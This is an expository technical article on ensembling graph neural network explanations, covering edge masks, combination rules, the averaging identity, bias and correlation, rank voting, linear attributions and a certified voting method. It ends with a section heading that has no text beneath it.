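# Combining graph neural network explanations from several models: what agreement shows and where it fails

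## Graph explanations and the ways of combining them

A graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges. Molecules, social networks and payment records can all be represented as graphs, and GNNs predict such things as whether a compound damages DNA or whether a transaction is fraudulent. A chemist who gets a prediction about a compound often also wants to know which part of the molecule produced it. The explanation is usually an edge mask, which gives each edge an importance score from 0 to 1.

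Edge masks can be unstable. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that networks of the same kind, trained on the same data with different random seeds, can mark different edges. One response is an explanation ensemble, which combines masks from several networks or several explanation methods so that the edges they agree on stand out. Agreement may mean that those edges really determine the answer, but it may also mean that the networks share a mistake. Even edges that are right for the task may not be the ones a particular network relied on.

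### A molecule as a graph

Nitrobenzene has a ring of six carbon atoms, a nitrogen atom bonded to one of them, and two oxygen atoms bonded to the nitrogen. Without its hydrogens, the molecule is a graph with nine nodes (the atoms) and nine edges (the bonds). Each node starts with a vector, a short list of numbers that records the atom's element. The whole graph has one label, such as 1 for "mutagenic" or 0 for "not mutagenic".

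The network computes by message passing. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois et al., 2019) divides each round of message passing, called a layer, into three steps. First, the network computes a message for every pair of joined nodes from their current vectors. Each node then aggregates the messages from its neighbours, and finally it updates its own vector from the aggregate and the vector's previous value. After one round, the nitrogen's vector carries information about the two oxygens. After two rounds, the neighbouring carbon's vector does too, and each further round carries that information one bond deeper into the ring. After the last round, a pooling step sums or averages the node vectors into one vector for the molecule, and a classifier uses it to compute the probability of each label.

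Because of this mixing, a score computed from the vectors at the two ends of a bond can reflect atoms outside that bond, so a high score on the carbon–nitrogen bond may be due to the neighboring oxygens.

The backbone is the architecture that does the message passing, and the common backbones differ mainly in how they aggregate. GIN adds up the neighbours' vectors and passes the sum, together with the node's own vector, through a small multilayer network. GCN takes a weighted average over the node and its neighbours, with weights that shrink as the number of neighbours grows. GraphSAGE takes the mean or maximum over the neighbours, or a random sample of them, and keeps the node's own vector separate when computing the update. GatedGCN computes a gate for each edge from the nodes at its two ends and multiplies the edge's message by that gate, so some neighbours count for more than others.

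Such differences affect what a network can easily detect. Suppose one entry of each atom's vector is 1 for oxygen and 0 for everything else. The nitrogen in nitrobenzene has three neighbours, two of them oxygens, so a sum gives 2, a plain mean 2/3 and a maximum 1. In a nitroso group, the nitrogen's neighbours are one carbon and one oxygen, so the sum is 1 and the mean 1/2, but the maximum is still 1. A network that aggregates by maximum therefore cannot use this entry to distinguish the two groups in one round. It has to reach the right label some other way, and its explanation may reflect that.

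### Explaining a finished network from outside

A post-hoc explainer is a method that scores the input of an already trained network without changing the network. GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, looks for a small subgraph Gₛ that by itself tells the network as much as possible about its own prediction Y. Leaving aside the node features, which the method can also select, the quantity to maximise is the mutual information

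MI(Y, Gₛ) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = Gₛ),

where H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Because the network is fixed, H(Y) is a constant, and the task reduces to finding the subgraph that leaves the network least uncertain.

Trying every subgraph is impractical. Nitrobenzene's nine bonds allow 512 selections, and thirty bonds allow more than a billion. GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge an adjustable number, squashes it into a mask score between 0 and 1, multiplies the edge by that score and runs the frozen network on the weakened graph. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the label being explained. A penalty on the sum of the scores keeps the explanation small, and a second penalty pushes each score towards 0 or 1. Finally, the method discards low-scoring edges.

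Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, object that the network was trained on whole graphs but the explainer tests it on masked ones, where its output may be a poor measure of how much the remaining edges reveal about the label. They also found that results varied widely across ten runs of another post-hoc method, PGExplainer, on Mutag, a dataset of molecules in which the nitro and amino groups of the mutagenic ones are treated as the correct explanation. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, PGExplainer's match with these annotations averaged 60.9, with a standard deviation of 17.1, although the networks it explained were all about 90% accurate. The original PGExplainer paper reported 87.3 on the same data for one selected network.

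Miao and colleagues attribute this spread to the networks, but their runs changed the explainer's seed along with the network, so the figures do not separate the two causes. Differences between masks are also not always errors, because an accurate post-hoc explainer should return different masks for two networks that rely on different bonds. The spread is a defect only if the reader takes the mask as a statement about chemistry.

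### Building the explanation into the network

A self-interpretable GNN scores a graph's edges, then predicts from the scored graph. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a chain of three components. The encoder, or backbone, computes a vector for every node. The explainer, a small network, turns the vectors at the two ends of each edge into a score, and these scores form the mask M. The encoder then runs again on the scored graph Gₛ = G ⊙ M, where each edge is weighted by its score, and the classifier predicts the label from the pooled result. During training the network usually draws edges at random according to their scores, but afterwards it uses the scores themselves.

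All three components learn together, under the objective

max I(Gₛ; Y) − βR(Gₛ).

The mutual information I(Gₛ; Y) measures how much the scored graph reveals about the true label, and training approximates it with the ordinary classification loss. R(Gₛ) is the conciseness regularization, a penalty on explanations that contain too much, and β sets its weight. Without the penalty, the network could give every edge a score of 1, which would explain nothing even though it loses no information. Tai and colleagues (2025) traced the disagreement between seeds to redundancy, meaning high scores on edges that the task does not need.

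Four frameworks recur in this literature, and they differ chiefly in the penalty.

- GAT, the graph attention network, learns attention weights from the classification loss alone and has no conciseness term.
- CAL, which Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, splits each graph into a causal and a trivial part. It trains the causal part to predict the label and the trivial part to predict every class equally, and it pairs causal parts with the trivial parts of other graphs so that the prediction stays the same whatever surrounds the causal part.
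- SMGNN, from Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, penalises the total of the scores relative to the number of edges.
- GSAT, the method of Miao and colleagues, keeps each edge at random with a learned probability p and penalises the distance between p and a preset value r, by default 0.7.

The GSAT penalty for one edge is p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r)). It is zero when p equals r and grows as p moves away from r in either direction. Training pushes p towards 1 for edges that the prediction depends on, because dropping them at random would harm it, and keeps p near r for the rest.

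Built-in explanations may not show what a prediction depends on, even though they are considered more trustworthy than post-hoc ones because the prediction passes through the mask. According to Tai and colleagues, CAL makes its final prediction from the full graph, so its mask does not limit what the classifier receives. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, showed that the explanations of self-interpretable networks can even be degenerate, meaning entirely unrelated to how the networks infer the labels.

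### What differs between the members of an ensemble

An ensemble needs members that differ, and a researcher can vary four things. The random seed sets the initial weights and the other random choices in training. The backbone determines how nodes aggregate messages. The explanation framework, such as SMGNN or GSAT, determines how a self-interpretable network learns its mask. The explainer, such as GNNExplainer or PGExplainer, is a method external to the network, so it can vary while the network stays the same. *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (Xu, Anguita and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for image recognition, where explanations disagree when the input, the model or the explanation technique changes.

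Much of the work that uses the word "cross-model" varies only the seed. EE, an ensemble method published in 2025, uses "cross-model inconsistency" as its signal. In Tai and colleagues' experiments on self-inconsistency, each EE ensemble pools five networks of a single framework, taken from ten that differ only in their seeds. The five share an architecture, training objective and data. If their masks agree on an edge, its score is probably not an accident of initialisation. But the agreement gives little reason to think that a GCN in place of a GIN, or GSAT in place of SMGNN, would have marked the same edge, because the pooled networks do not differ in architecture or framework.

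The term "post-hoc" is also confusing. The same paper calls EE a "post-hoc explanation calibration" method, but EE is post-hoc only in that it acts after training. It does not belong with GNNExplainer, because the masks it combines are built-in ones, which the self-interpretable networks produced as part of their predictions.

### Rules for combining masks

The simplest rule is to take the mean of the members' scores for each edge. A rank vote uses only the order of the scores. It ranks each member's edges from most to least important and selects the edges with the best average rank. An intersection keeps only the edges that every member selects, for instance by scoring them above 0.5. The invented scores below show that the rules can give different results even for three bonds of one molecule.

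| Bond | Network A | Network B | Network C | Mean score | Average rank | In the intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen–oxygen | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.0 | yes |
| Carbon–nitrogen | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.47 | 2.3 | no |
| Carbon–carbon (ring) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 2.7 | no |

The mean ranks the ring bond above the carbon–nitrogen bond because network B scores it so highly. The rank vote reverses the order because A and C both rank the carbon–nitrogen bond higher. The intersection drops both bonds. It is the strictest rule, and each added network makes it stricter, because it drops even a necessary bond if one network misses it.

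Researchers can also combine the members' scores in a weighted sum and fit the weights to some target. Fitting them to annotated edges requires ground-truth explanations, which most practical problems lack. Fitting them to predictive accuracy requires only labels, but it favors any mask that contains enough information to predict from, so a redundant mask can do as well as a precise one.

Scores from different frameworks also need rescaling before averaging. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) analysed the idealised case in which training pushes every score to an extreme. There, SMGNN-type penalties drive scores to 0 or 1, whereas GSAT-type penalties drive them to r or 1. If r is 0.7, an edge that GSAT treats as irrelevant still scores 0.7, which would indicate strong relevance in SMGNN.

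For example, GSAT might score two edges 1.0 and 0.7, the highest and lowest values on its scale, while SMGNN scores them 0.4 and 0.8. The plain means are 0.70 and 0.75, so the second edge ranks higher. Rescaling GSAT's scores to run from 0 to 1 changes them to 1 and 0, so the means become 0.70 and 0.40 and the first edge ranks clearly higher. Intersecting the two explanations at a common threshold of 0.5 works even less well, because GSAT would select every edge and the result would be SMGNN's selection.

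Trained networks do not follow the idealised case exactly. In Tai and colleagues' experiments with a GIN backbone on MUTAGENICITY, a larger set of molecules, the average edge score was about 0.44 for GSAT and 0.21 for SMGNN. GSAT's average is higher, as expected, but it could not be 0.44 if all scores lay between 0.7 and 1. A researcher who pools the two frameworks should therefore check the actual range of the scores and not assume that r is the minimum. Ranking the edges avoids this problem, but it always puts some edge on top, even in a graph where the network found no important edges. Stretching each graph's scores to the full range has a similar drawback, because it magnifies small random differences.

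### Plausibility, faithfulness and consistency

An explanation can be good in several senses, and the evidence on ensembles makes little sense until these are apart.

Plausibility is how well a mask matches the edges that people have annotated as the right answer. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen annotated edge scores higher than a randomly chosen other edge. Suppose the annotated edges of nitrobenzene are its two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, and a mask gives them 0.9 and 0.8, the carbon–nitrogen bond 0.85 and each ring bond 0.3. Pairing each of the two annotated bonds with each of the seven others gives 14 pairs. The annotated bond scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUC is 13/14, or about 0.93, which papers usually print as 93%. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so squeezing them all into the range from 0.7 to 1 without changing their order would leave it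 the same. A mask can therefore do very well on this measure while scoring every edge highly.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what a given network uses to predict. Azzolin and colleagues define it through two tests. An explanation is sufficient to the degree that the prediction stays the same when the rest of the graph changes, and necessary to the degree that changing the explanation changes the prediction. An explanation can be sufficient without being necessary. If a classifier outputs "yes" whenever a graph contains at least one edge, any single edge is sufficient, but in a graph with many edges no single one is necessary. Simpler tests, called fidelity, keep or remove the explanation and check whether the predicted class changes. The version that keeps it, FID, is the share of graphs whose predicted class changes when the network receives only the explanation, so lower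 is better. Networks may respond oddly to such reduced graphs, which makes the results harder to interpret.

In an ensemble, consistency means that separately trained networks produce similar explanations for the same input, and a lack of agreement is called cross-model inconsistency. One measure of this inconsistency is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edges on which two selected subgraphs differ. For example, if two networks each select the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, but one also selects the carbon–nitrogen bond and the other a ring bond, the SHD is 2. SHD compares the selected edges, not their scores, so it also depends on how many edges each network may select.

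Other papers define consistency differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) requires an explanation method to return the same explanation for identical inputs, which is always true for a single deterministic network. In *On the Consistency of GNN Explainability Methods*, consistency means that explanations stay similar when a minor change to the graph leaves the prediction intact. A network's explanations can meet both definitions and still differ from those of the same network trained with another random seed.

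Explanations can score well on one quality and poorly on another. On BA-2MOTIFS, a synthetic dataset in which the label depends on whether a random graph has a house-shaped or a ring-shaped piece attached, Tai and colleagues report an average AUC of 99.7% for SMGNN with a GraphSAGE backbone, so the masks were almost perfectly plausible. But the FID was 28.1%, meaning that the prediction changed on more than a quarter of the graphs when the network received only the explanation. On MUTAGENICITY, a version of GAT with an additional training term showed the opposite pattern, with an FID of 0 and an AUC of only 81.8%. Its average edge score was 99.99%, so the explanation was practically the whole molecule, and the prediction stayed the same because the network's input had barely changed.

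Plausible masks can also be inconsistent. Suppose two networks both rank the nitrogen–oxygen bonds of nitrobenzene first, then each adds three ring bonds from opposite halves of the ring. Both masks have a perfect AUC, but their five-edge selections differ on six edges.

Masks can be consistent across networks and still be implausible. Sui and colleagues describe training data in which most mutagenic molecules happen to contain carbon rings, so a network can learn the ring as a shortcut and ignore the nitro group. If several networks learn this shortcut, their masks may all mark the ring. Those masks would be consistent and faithful to the networks but wrong about the chemistry.

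Two classifiers can have identical explanations even when they apply different rules. Azzolin and colleagues compare a classifier that checks whether a graph has at least one edge with another that checks whether every node has a neighbour. The two have the same minimal explanations for every graph they both accept, because the smallest subgraph that suffices for a "yes" is a single edge, and any edge will do. Adding one isolated node to such a graph changes the second classifier's output to "no" but doesn't change the first's.

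## Theory: which errors averaging removes and which it leaves

The belief that averaging explanations cancels their errors rests partly on a short proof in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (Rieger and Hansen, 2019). Rieger and Hansen assume that every input has a "true" explanation, which nobody can observe, and calculate how far the mean of several explanations is from it. They combined heatmaps that different explainers had made for one image classifier, but the algebra works for any lists of scores, including the edge masks of several GNNs.

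### The mean against its members

Write Eⱼ for the explanation of member j, Ē for the mean of all the members' explanations and Ê for the true one. The error of an explanation is its squared distance from Ê: take the difference in score on each edge, square it and add up over the edges. For every member,

Eⱼ − Ê = (Eⱼ − Ē) + (Ē − Ê).

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. The second bracket is the same for all members, and the first brackets add up to zero across members, because Ē is their mean. The products therefore vanish in the average over members, which leaves

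average of ‖Eⱼ − Ê‖² = ‖Ē − Ê‖² + average of ‖Eⱼ − Ē‖².

The left side is the members' average error. The right side is the error of the mean explanation plus the spread of the members around it. The spread cannot be negative, so the mean explanation's error is at most the members' average error, and the difference equals the spread.

Suppose an edge has a true score of 1 and three networks score it 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.36, which average about 0.207. The mean score is 0.6, with a squared error of 0.16, and the difference of 0.047 is the variance of the three scores. The mean's error is lower than the networks' average error but 16 times the first network's, because the proof does not guarantee that averaging will beat the best network.

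In practice, averaging sometimes beats the best single explainer and sometimes does not. Rieger and Hansen scored explanations on ImageNet photographs by removing the image regions marked as important and measuring how far the classifier's output fell. The mean beat every individual explainer on four networks and tied with the best on a fifth, but on the simpler MNIST digits it was only among the better methods. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, measured how badly explanations predict a network's response to changes in its input. On the image network ResNet18, the mean of seven explainers scored 2.928, worse than the best single explainer's 2.916 (lower is better).

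The mean can have a lower error than every network it averages when the networks are accurate on different edges. Suppose two edges both have a true score of 1, and one network gives them 1 and 0 while another gives them 0 and 1. Each network has a total squared error of 1, and the mean has only 0.5. On a single edge with a true score of 0 or 1, the mean cannot have a lower error than the best network. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the errors on that edge all have the same sign and cannot cancel.

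The identity also holds for any target Ê. Given several masks of nitrobenzene, the mean is at least as close to Ê as the members are on average, whether Ê marks the nitro group or the carbon ring. The spread is the same in both cases because it depends only on the masks. The proof therefore can't be used to decide which target is right. It also requires a single target. If two networks rely on different edges and their masks, (1, 0) and (0, 1), match those edges exactly, each mask has zero error for its own network. The mean mask has an error of 0.5 for both, so averaging makes the explanations less faithful.

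Krogh and Vedelsby proved the identity for predictions in 1994. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, complain that people often cite it as the reason all ensembles work, although this form holds only for squared error and a plain arithmetic mean. Papers on graph explanations mostly report AUC, to which the identity does not apply. Suppose a graph has one annotated edge and one other edge, and three networks score them, in that order, (0.6, 0.5), (0.6, 0.5) and (0, 1). Two networks rank the edges correctly and one does not, so the average AUC is 0.67. The mean scores are 0.40 and 0.67, which puts the wrong edge first, so the AUC of the mean is 0. The mean still has a lower squared error against the annotation (1, 0) than the networks have on average, 0.80 compared with 0.94.

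A large spread isn't good in itself either. If the third network in the first example had scored its edge 0.1 instead of 0.4, the spread would have more than doubled, from 0.047 to 0.107, but the mean's error would have risen from 0.16 to 0.25, because the extra disagreement came from a worse member. Wood and colleagues argue for this reason that disagreement should be traded off against the quality of the individual members rather than maximised.

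### Errors that the members share

The identity describes masks that already exist. Predicting what more networks would add requires a model of how their errors arise. *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles* (Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo, 2005) presents one for networks that predict numbers, following earlier work by Ueda and Nakano. Edge scores are also numbers, so the model can be applied to them.

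Let the score that network i gives to an edge be

sᵢ = t + b + eᵢ,

where t is the true score, b is a bias that all the networks share, and eᵢ is a random error with mean zero and variance σ². Any two networks' random errors have correlation ρ. The mean of M networks keeps the whole of b, since averaging identical terms changes nothing. The variance of its random part is the sum of M variances σ² and M(M − 1) covariances ρσ², divided by M². The expected squared error is therefore

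b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/M].

Only the last term shrinks as M grows. For example, a ring bond may have nothing to do with the label (t = 0) but still get an average score of 0.3 from networks of a given kind (b = 0.3). Scores from individual networks might vary around this average with a standard deviation of 0.2 (σ² = 0.04) and a correlation of 0.3.

| Networks | Squared bias | Remaining variance | Expected squared error |
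|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.0400 | 0.1300 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.0260 | 0.1160 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.0176 | 0.1076 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.0148 | 0.1048 |
| No limit | 0.09 | 0.0120 | 0.1020 |

Averaging five networks cuts the error by about 17%, and averaging any number of networks could not cut it by more than 22%. Averaging M networks removes a fraction 1 − 1/M of the removable error, whatever the values of b, σ² and ρ, so five networks already remove four fifths of it.

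A user of the ensemble sees the masks but not t, so can compute only how much the networks' scores vary. The usual variance estimate has an expected value of σ²(1 − ρ), here 0.028. It includes neither ρσ² nor b, because the correlated part of the errors and b both shift all the scores together. If b were zero, the five-network mean would have an expected squared error of 0.0176 instead of 0.1076, about a sixth as much, but the five masks would differ from one another by the same amount. When disagreement is low, adding more networks of the same kind would therefore change little. Low disagreement gives no information about b, so estimating b requires something other than the masks, such as annotated edges.

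Whether an error counts toward b or ρ depends on what one treats as random. Wood and colleagues point out that the randomness in such formulas may come from the training data or from any other chance element of training, such as the initial weights. Networks that differ only in their seeds all see the same data. If one regards those data as fixed, the runs are independent, so ρ is zero, and any error that all the networks make because of a quirk in the data set counts as bias. If one imagines drawing new data as well, that error counts as random and correlated across the networks. In the example, the floor is 0.102 either way. The 0.09 from the bias and the 0.012 from the correlation are both part of the error that all members share.

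When an ensemble mixes different kinds of network, its members' biases can differ. Brown and colleagues show that the expected spread then contains an extra term, the average squared distance between each member's expected output and the ensemble's. Suppose a bond's true score lies somewhere in the middle of the scale, and networks with a GIN backbone overrate it by 0.3 while networks with a GCN backbone underrate it by 0.1. Averaging one of each leaves a bias of 0.1. The squared bias falls from an average of 0.05 to 0.01, and the other 0.04 appears as disagreement. A bias that both backbones share adds nothing to the disagreement. In theory, then, varying the backbone as well as the seed helps because differing biases can partly cancel, but the gain depends on how different the resulting networks are, which has to be measured.

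Brown and colleagues reduce correlation by training the members together, with a penalty that pushes their errors in opposite directions. When ρ is negative, the formula can give a lower value than it does for independent networks. Their training objective also includes the distance between each member's output and the known correct value. Explanations rarely have a known correct value, and a penalty that only pushed the masks apart could increase the spread by making the masks worse.

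### Voting on ranks

Ordering the edges by their average rank is the Borda count of voting theory. Another rule, Kemeny–Young, chooses the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the members' rankings, counted over all pairs of edges. Both rules have a statistical justification. It treats each member's ranking π as a noisy copy of one true ranking π\*, and it rests on two assumptions. The members' rankings must be independent of each other once the true ranking is given, and the probability of a ranking must fall exponentially with its distance d from the truth:

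P(π | π\*) ∝ exp(−γ d(π, π\*)),

where γ sets how quickly the probability falls.

The best-known version is the Mallows model. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) describes it as a voter who compares every pair of candidates, gets each pair right with a fixed probability p above one half, and starts again if the answers form a cycle. The distance is the number of pairs in the wrong order, and each additional wrong pair multiplies a ranking's probability by (1 − p)/p. For p = 2/3, this factor is 1/2. If the candidates are three bonds, there are six possible rankings. The true one has a probability of 8/21, the two with one wrong pair have 4/21 each, the two with two wrong pairs have 2/21 each, and the complete reversal has 1/21.

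In this model Kemeny–Young returns the most probable true ranking, and Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no other rule recovers the truth from fewer votes at a given level of reliability. The number of votes it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For the Borda count, they prove an upper limit that grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates. A rule that counts only first places needs exponentially many votes, because the weakest candidates almost never come first. With nine bonds and p = 2/3, the bond at the bottom of the true ranking comes first in one vote out of 511 on average.

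Caragiannis and Micha (2017), in *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes*, extended this negative result to voters who each approve their k favourite candidates. They found that for every k, the number of voters needed grows exponentially with the number of candidates. A researcher who counts how many networks place an edge among their top k uses this rule. The result is less damaging for explanations because it concerns recovering the entire ranking. An explanation of nitrobenzene has to separate the nitrogen–oxygen bonds from the ring bonds, but it doesn't have to rank the ring bonds against each other.

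The two rules correspond to different noise models. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, construct a model for the Borda count in which a vote becomes half as likely for each place it lowers the true winner. They also show that if votes need not be independent, every voting rule is the maximum likelihood estimator under some noise model, since the model can assign probability zero to every combination of votes on which the rule would be wrong. A claim that a rule gives the most likely explanation is therefore empty without a reason to think the votes are independent.

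There is little reason to think that the errors in different explanations are independent. Xu and colleagues point out that different explainers applied to one network all depend on that network, and that networks trained on the same data all depend on those data. In their tests on images, however, the shape of the noise mattered more than this dependence.

Voting can still find the right answer when voters are not independent. *Ranked Voting on Social Networks* (Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, 2015) models voters who talk to their neighbours before they vote. Each conversation produces a noisy estimate of every candidate's quality, and each voter averages the estimates from their own conversations. Neighbours' votes are correlated because they share a conversation. Under mild conditions on how voters weigh their conversations, Kemeny–Young and related rules still find the true ranking as the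 number of voters grows, even when some conversations are noisier than others. But every estimate in this model is centred on the true quality, so the shared evidence is right on average. If the estimates were all centred too high for one candidate, as when every network in an ensemble has learned to overrate the ring, more voters would only make the wrong result more certain.

The assumption that there is one true ranking can also fail. For example, a molecule might have two nitro groups, either of which would be enough to make it mutagenic. Half the networks might rely on one group and half on the other, so their rankings would cluster around two centres. A model that assumes the rankings scatter around a single centre would then be wrong, however many networks there are.

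### Attributions that are linear in the model

For some explanation methods, the mean of the members' explanations is exactly the explanation of the model that averages their outputs. An attribution is a score for how much an input feature, such as an edge, contributed to the output. An attribution method is linear in the model if the attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of the attributions for the individual models.

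The Shapley value is one such method. It adds the features to the input one at a time and records how much the output changes when feature i arrives, averaged over all the possible orders. For a set S of features that are already present, the change is f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S). If the model is the average of M networks,

F = (f₁ + … + f_M)/M,

then each change in F is the average of the changes in the individual networks. So each Shapley value of F is the average of their Shapley values. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) relies on this to explain bagged and boosted ensembles, two standard kinds whose output is a linear combination of the members' outputs.

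Integrated gradients, a method that follows the output along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x, has the same property. Its score for feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, and integration preserves this. But all the networks must use the same baseline, or the path and the factor in front of the integral would differ between networks. Similarly, Shapley values require all the networks to use the same rule for representing an absent feature.

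In this case, the combined explanation describes F, a predictor that one can run, as accurately as the attribution method describes any model. That accuracy does not establish whether F bases its predictions on the right part of the molecule.

The equality is easy to break by accident. If the attributions explain each network's raw scores, F must average raw scores too. Converting raw scores to probabilities is not linear, so the mean attribution does not explain an ensemble that averages probabilities. Rescaling each explanation before averaging also breaks the equality. Suppose network A attributes 8 and 2 to two edges, and network B attributes 0.1 and 0.9. F's attributions are their means, 4.05 and 1.45, so the first edge ranks higher. If each network's attributions are first scaled to add up to one, as in Rieger and Hansen's procedure, the means are 0.45 and 0.55, and the second edge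 ranks higher. Rescaling may still be sensible if each network should count equally, but the result no longer explains F.

Learned masks do not have this property, because each mask is the solution of an optimisation problem, and averaging the solutions does not generally solve the problem for the averaged model. Suppose one network outputs the weight of edge a and another outputs the weight of edge b, and a post-hoc explainer chooses mask scores between 0 and 1 that maximise the output minus 0.3 times the sum of the scores. For the first network the best mask is (1, 0), because including edge a adds 1 to the output and 0.3 to the penalty, while including edge b adds only to the penalty. For the second network the best mask is (0, 1), so the mean mask is (0.5, 0.5). In the averaged model, each edge adds 0.5 to the output and 0.3 to the penalty, so the best mask is (1, 1). If the penalty coefficient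 is 0.6 instead, the individual masks stay the same, but the averaged model's mask becomes (0, 0). No coefficient between 0 and 1 makes (0.5, 0.5) the only best mask, even though both networks are linear.

The gap is even wider for self-interpretable networks, because an ensemble that averages their predictions runs each network on its own masked graph and never uses the mean mask.

Selecting the top k edges also breaks linearity. Suppose one network attributes 0.5, 0.4 and 0 to three edges, and another attributes 0, 0.4 and 0.5. If we keep only each network's top edge, the first and third edges get one vote each and the middle edge gets none. But the averaged model's attributions are 0.25, 0.4 and 0.25, so the middle edge ranks first. Averaging the attributions before selecting edges avoids the problem.

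### Choosing the weights instead of fixing them

The plain mean gives every member the same weight. Decker and colleagues combine several explainers of a single network using non-negative weights that sum to one. For each prediction, they choose the weights that do best on a stated measure of quality.

One of their measures, infidelity, works as follows. Change the input x by a random perturbation I. If φ is the attribution, I·φ is the change in output that the attribution predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the change that really occurs. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two. Another measure, average sensitivity, records how much the explanation moves when the input moves slightly. Both fit the general form

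Q(φ) = E‖γ₁φ − γ₂‖²,

in which γ₁ extracts some quantity from the explanation and γ₂ is the value that quantity ought to have. For measures of this form, finding the best weights is a quadratic problem that standard software solves exactly.

Two theorems support the method. The first is a weighted version of the identity for the mean, in which the combined explanation's Q equals the weighted average of the members' Q minus a term for their disagreement. Rieger and Hansen's result is the special case where γ₁ is the identity and γ₂ is the true explanation. The second theorem covers estimating Q from a limited number m of test perturbations. With high probability, the estimated weights come within a margin of the best possible ones, and that margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

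Unlike the plain mean, the optimal combination can be guaranteed to do at least as well as the best single explainer on the measure that the weights optimise, because the weights can all go to that explainer. The guarantee doesn't extend to other measures. On ResNet18, weights chosen for infidelity lowered it to 2.595, well below the best single explainer's 2.916, but weights chosen for stability alone gave an infidelity of 2.956, slightly worse than the plain mean. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) contains an earlier result that also concerns stability. With suitably chosen weights, the combination of two explanations is at most as sensitive to small input changes as the less sensitive of the two. This kind of stability is easy to achieve without explaining anything, since a mask that never changes is perfectly stable.

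The infidelity guarantee provides a kind of correctness, but only about one network. It needs no annotated edges because γ₂ comes from that network's own measured responses. For an ensemble, one would first have to choose which responses to use. If they were those of the averaged model F, for instance, the optimised explanation would be about F. Decker and colleagues also concede that a weakness common to all the explainers can carry over into the combination. The weights can only redistribute importance among the available explanations, so if all of them give an essential edge a score of zero, the combined score is zero too.

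### A certificate for voted explanations

*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gives a firmer guarantee, specifically for GNNs. It considers an attacker who adds or deletes a few edges to change the explanation while keeping the prediction the same. Its method, XGNNCert, limits the change in the explanation by taking a vote across many altered versions of the input graph.

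XGNNCert sorts all possible edges into T groups with a hash function, which maps each pair of nodes to a number in a fixed but arbitrary-looking way. The actual graph's edges in group i form the core of subgraph i. This core is too sparse to explain, so XGNNCert adds edges from a selection of the other groups, taken from the complete graph, in which every pair of nodes is joined. The added edges are the same whatever edges the actual graph has. Each edge an attacker changes therefore affects only one subgraph, so changing M edges affects at most M of the T subgraphs.

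The same GNN classifies every subgraph, and the majority determines the label. An explainer then scores the edges of each subgraph that received that label, and each subgraph's highest-scoring edges, by default the top 30%, receive one vote each. The final explanation consists of the k edges of the real graph with the most votes.

The certificate comes from counting votes. Suppose the explanation has five edges and we want to guarantee that at least two of them survive an attack. The guarantee fails only if four outside edges overtake the explanation's second-strongest edge. Suppose that edge has 40 votes and the fourth-strongest outside edge, counting those an attacker could insert, has 29. Each altered edge changes at most one subgraph, which can remove at most one vote from the former and add at most one to the latter, so the lead of 11 shrinks by at most 2. After five alterations, the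 lead is still at least 1. Provided the vote on the label is also safe, at least two edges are therefore certain, not just statistically likely, to survive, whichever five edges the attacker alters.

Li and colleagues' guarantee is about stability. It compares the explanation after an attack with the one before, which they assume is accurate. On a synthetic data set where the correct explanation is a house-shaped piece, they report that at least two of its five edges are safe against an average of 6.2 arbitrary changes. That figure applies to the correct edges only under their assumption. If the original explanation is wrong, the guarantee means only that part of the wrong explanation will stay in place.

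The voting also reduces accuracy somewhat. With the explainer PGExplainer and 70 subgraphs, the share of selected edges that were correct fell from 0.740 to 0.725 on the house data and from 0.552 to 0.468 on a set of molecules where the benzene ring is the correct explanation. Using more subgraphs generally strengthens the certificate, but past some point each subgraph becomes too sparse to explain well. Without the edges filled in from the complete graph, accuracy on the house data was only 0.053.

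XGNNCert is an ensemble over versions of one input, and all the votes come from the same network. If that network has learned to use the carbon ring as a shortcut, it can do so on every subgraph. The certificate does not cover retraining the network with another seed, because that can change all 70 subgraphs' votes at once.

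## Benchmark tests with annotated answers: pooling self-interpretable networks

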